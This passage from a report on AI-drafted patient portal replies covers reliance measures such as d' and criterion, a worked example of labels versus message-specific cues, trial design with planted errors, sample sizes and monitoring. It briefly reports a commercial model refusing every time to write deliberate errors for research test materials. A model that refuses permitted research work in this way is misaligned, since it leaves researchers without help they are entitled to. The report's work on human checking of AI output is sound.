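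The cost also depends on when patients need an answer. To cover the line day and night, the clinic needs someone available for 168 hours a week, even if the contacts take only six hours. The contacts also won't be evenly spaced. If 12 patients call a single nurse at once on Monday morning and each call takes six minutes, the last patient waits 66 minutes. Giving the job to nurses who already answer urgent calls would be cheaper, but they would need to see the AI's message.

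Six hours is still much less than the 100 hours needed to review 2,000 drafts carefully at three minutes each, so a health system might drop review and rely on the fallback. But if 40 of the messages contain a serious error, and the patients who receive them are no more likely than others to get in touch, the nurse will hear from only about one of the 40. For her to hear from half of them, many would first need a reason to suspect that something was wrong.

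## Measuring whether a label improves reliance

A label makes patients better at catching errors only if it leads them to question wrong messages more than accurate ones. To measure this, researchers need to include both kinds of message and know which are wrong. The Duke experiment, for example, could not measure it because all its messages were accurate.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and concluded that trust ratings don't show whether people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people received advice on sorting images. Those who trusted it more gained more from correct advice (correlation 0.38) but also lost more from incorrect advice (−0.39).

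### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Researchers usually call calibrated reliance "appropriate reliance". Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a measure that many later experiments use. Each person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. The researchers then calculate two shares:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
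- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where she was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

Chanda's physicians, for example, kept a correct answer in 31 of 48 cases, which is a relative self-reliance of 65 per cent.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose from 30 to 39 per cent, while relative self-reliance barely changed, from 72 to 69 per cent. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the improvement.

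This measure fits portal messages poorly. A patient who asks whether her potassium level is dangerous usually has no answer of her own to keep or give up, and asking her to commit to one might make her more careful than she would be at home. The measure also leaves out cases where the patient and the AI make the same mistake, such as overlooking pregnancy. Recording which messages patients question is simpler.

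### Hits, false alarms and d'

The hit rate is the share of wrong messages that patients question, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound messages that they question. Signal detection theory uses these two rates to measure separately how well patients tell wrong messages from sound ones and how readily they question messages in general. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend this theory for studying how well people detect AI errors.

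Sensitivity, written d', measures how well someone tells wrong messages from sound ones:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50 per cent, −1.28 for 10 per cent and −1.41 for 8 per cent. If patients question wrong and sound messages equally often, d' is zero, however many they question.

The criterion, c, measures how much evidence someone needs before questioning a message:

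c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A patient who becomes warier of everything has a lower c but the same d'. (Some papers define the terms the other way round. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice. This leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c.)

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows why d' and the criterion need to be measured separately. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, and some got recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. The recommendations lowered people's criterion, meaning they accepted a theme on weaker evidence, but had no significant effect on d' or overall accuracy. People who knew more about the task had a higher d', but their criterion was no different.

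### A thousand replies

In this invented example, a clinic sends 1,000 replies, of which 30 are wrong and 970 are sound.

| What patients see | Wrong replies questioned | Sound replies questioned | Wrong replies missed | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3 (10%) | 97 (10%) | 27 | 0 |
| A general AI label | 4.5 (15%) | 145.5 (15%) | 25.5 | 0 |
| A message-specific cue | 15 (50%) | about 78 (8%) | 15 | 1.4 |

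With the general label, patients catch one and a half more errors on average, but only because they question more replies overall. The share of queries that concern a wrong reply stays at 3%. With the cue, for example a link that shows the patient's prescription next to the dose in the reply, patients send fewer queries in total and catch five times as many errors. The share of queries that concern a wrong reply rises to about 16%.

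Overall accuracy would be a misleading way to compare these results. If following a sound reply and questioning a wrong one both count as correct, patients with the cue handle about 907 of the 1,000 replies correctly, while patients who never question anything handle 970 correctly but miss every error. Overall scores can also mislead in real experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people were no better at telling correct from incorrect advice, and they overrode about 38 per cent of the incorrect advice when it came with explanations and 40 per cent when it did not.

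A general warning could plausibly produce the result in the second row of the table. Peters and Scharlau had people sort 216 images alone and then with mock AI advice. They told some participants to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. The advice improved d' by 0.85 in that group and 0.89 in the other. The sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice and was not clearly better protected from incorrect advice. But they received the instruction only before they started. Peters and Scharlau cite another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen did reduce reliance on wrong answers, so a label on every message could work better.

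Research on news suggests the same. The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* measures people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones separately from their general scepticism. Showing a headline's source had no significant effect on either.

The third row is more encouraging. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for it, since people in that study relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. A real cue could still be much less effective than the invented one.

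### Missed errors and needless queries

The general label produces 48.5 extra needless queries for 1.5 extra errors caught, or about 32 needless queries for each extra error caught. It is therefore worthwhile only if missing an error is at least 32 times as bad as a needless query. That may well be true of a wrong dose of a blood thinner, but it isn't true of a wrong clinic opening time.

But if every query is worth the burden it creates when patients can't tell which replies are wrong, the clinic should want every reply checked. A clinician can do this with less burden overall. If each query took six minutes and staff always recognised the error once a patient asked, staff would spend about 200 minutes for each extra error that patients caught. A clinician who spent three minutes on each draft and caught only half of the errors would also need about 200 minutes per error, but patients would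 not worry about sound advice or delay following it.

When patients can partly tell wrong replies from sound ones, signal detection theory also gives the best point at which to start asking. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, set out the standard formula. In simplified form, it is:

threshold = (sound replies ÷ wrong replies) × (cost of a needless query ÷ cost of a missed error)

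If 970 replies are sound and 30 are wrong, and a missed error is 12 times as bad as a needless query, patients should question a reply when its warning signs are at least about 2.7 times as likely in a wrong reply as in a sound one. This threshold matches the cue in the example, where patients question 50 per cent of wrong replies and 8 per cent of sound ones. If a missed error is 100 times as bad, patients with the same d' should question about 93 per cent of wrong replies and 54 per cent of sound ones. The clinic would then get more than 500 needless queries per thousand replies and need far more staff to answer them.

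*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of loss in a similar way. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. A general label can reduce reliance loss if patients currently question replies too little, but it can reduce discrimination loss only if it also prompts them to look for signs that a particular reply is wrong.

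### A trial of labels and fallback

A trial could randomly assign patients to one of four groups: no label and no fallback, a label only, a fallback only, or both. Each participant would see an imaginary patient's medicine bottles, recent test results and last visit note, and read five replies to her in random order, one wrong and four sound. This error rate is much higher than the realistic 3 in 100 and might make people more suspicious than they would be at home. But at 3 in 100, each person would have to read about 33 replies to see one error.

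The researchers would write each reply in two versions that differ only in the planted error, so that length or tone couldn't give the error away. They would need many pairs, perhaps 20, because results from a few texts may not apply to others. Some errors should be easy for patients to check, such as a dose that contradicts the bottle, and others should be harder, such as advice to wait when the patient needs care today. Each person should also see at least one error-free reply that contains surprising but correct advice. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, recommend this because a test that counts only the errors people catch rewards them for being suspicious.

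When they instructed a commercial AI model to state a falsehood about the test materials, it refused in all five runs, so they used code to insert errors into its drafts. When the model was given a draft and its source, it corrected every error in all 15 runs, so participants in an online trial could find the planted errors by pasting both texts into a chatbot. Researchers should ask participants whether they did this, but shouldn't exclude those who did, since real patients may do the same.

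A fifth group could see a message-specific cue, such as highlighting on doubtful passages. Some planted errors should then be left unmarked, because marking is most likely to miss a model's confident mistakes, according to *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain text.

After each reply, participants would say what they would do next. The researchers would wait until after the last reply to ask whether anything had looked wrong, because asking earlier would prompt people to search for errors. A query should count as a hit or a false alarm regardless of the reason for it, so that the two rates are comparable. The researchers should record separately whether the participant named the planted error, because someone could query a reply over its greeting without noticing the wrong dose. They should also measure trust, but not as a substitute for behaviour, because in the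 experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, warnings lowered trust without significantly reducing the chatbot's influence.

The fallback has to work in the trial too. Participants who press the button should get an answer from a study nurse within the promised time and then make a final decision. Otherwise, the trial would test only the effect of promising help.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that a disclaimer works only if people notice it, understand it and consider it relevant. The trial should therefore check all three at the end. The main analysis should still include people who missed the label, because many patients will also miss it in practice.

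If a study plants medical errors, someone may remember the wrong advice and follow it. The researchers should tell participants at the start that the replies are invented, that nobody should apply them to their own care, and that a full explanation will follow. They should exclude people who take the medicines mentioned in the replies. In the debriefing, they should show each planted error next to the correct advice and ask participants to repeat the correct version. People who leave early need the same information. In a milder precedent, Peters and Scharlau gave participants mock advice with known errors and explained the purpose afterwards, with approval from an ethics committee.

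### How many people the trial needs

Suppose patients without a label notice 20 per cent of errors and the researchers want to detect a rise to 30 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing an effect where there is none and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the bell curve. If each person reads one wrong reply, the number needed in each group is:

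n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

But hits can rise without any improvement in discrimination. If patients also question 14 per cent of sound replies instead of 8 per cent, d' stays at about 0.56. To show that d' rises when false alarms remain at 8 per cent, the trial needs about 425 people per group, if each person sees four sound replies and all answers are treated as independent.

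The trial needs far more people to test for an interaction, meaning whether the label works differently when there is a fallback. The interaction could be positive if the fallback gives doubtful patients something to do, or negative if it reassures them so much that they stop checking.

| What the trial should detect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The label raises errors noticed from 20% to 30% | 290 | 580 in two groups |
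| The label raises d' (hits from 20% to 30%, false alarms steady at 8%) | 425 | 850 in two groups |
| The label adds 10 points without a fallback and none with one | 542 | 2,168 in four groups |
| The label adds 10 points without a fallback and 5 with one | 2,253 | 9,012 in four groups |

An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate combines the random error of four groups instead of two. Detecting a 10-point interaction takes about twice as many people per group, and twice as many groups, as detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. Interactions are also often smaller than the main effect, and halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed. A trial with 290 people in each of the four groups could test the label on its own, but its estimate of the interaction would have a margin of error of about 10 points.

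Participants may also do better than patients who read a message in a hurry. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people judged 72.7 per cent of news headlines correctly without time pressure and 69.6 per cent with it.

### What to monitor after launch

Reliance can change with experience, but Raees and Papangelis found that few experiments have studied how. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, people's trust fell when the advice got much worse and did not recover when the advice improved, but their performance with the advice did recover. A clinic that surveyed only trust could therefore misjudge how patients use the messages.

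After launch, the clinic no longer knows which replies are wrong. Counting the errors that patients report gives the hits but not the misses, so clinicians also have to check a random sample of the unquestioned replies, without knowing which replies patients questioned. In the example with the cue, they might check all 93 questioned replies and 300 of the other 907. They would expect to find 15 errors among the questioned replies and about 5 among the 300, which suggests that patients missed about 15 among all 907. But with so few errors in the sample, the true hit rate could plausibly be from 30 to 75 per cent. With ten times as many replies, the range would narrow to about 43 to 57 per cent.

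| What to monitor | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Hits and false alarms, from queries and random checks | Queries rise but d' does not |
| Queries per 100 labelled replies, month by month | An early rise fades while the error rate stays the same |
| Sound advice that patients delay or ignore | More missed tests or uncollected prescriptions after labelled replies |
| Time until a person answers, and how many patients give up | Patients act on a wrong reply before anyone responds |
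| Time clinicians spend on review, and errors left in sent replies | Review gets quicker and more errors reach patients |
| Results by language, education and age | Errors noticed rise only among patients who already noticed the most |
| Labels compared with the drafting logs | Labels appear on replies with no AI text, or are missing from AI drafts |

The clinic should decide before launch how large a change would make it revise or withdraw the label. To separate the label's effect from that of other changes, it could first introduce the label in a randomly chosen half of its practices, or randomise the wording if the law requires a label.

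The share of queries that uncover an error is easy to track but can mislead, because it falls when errors become rarer, even if patients are just as good at spotting them. If a better model reduced wrong replies from 30 to 10 per thousand, and patients still questioned 50 per cent of wrong replies and 8 per cent of sound ones, the share would fall from 16 to 6 per cent.
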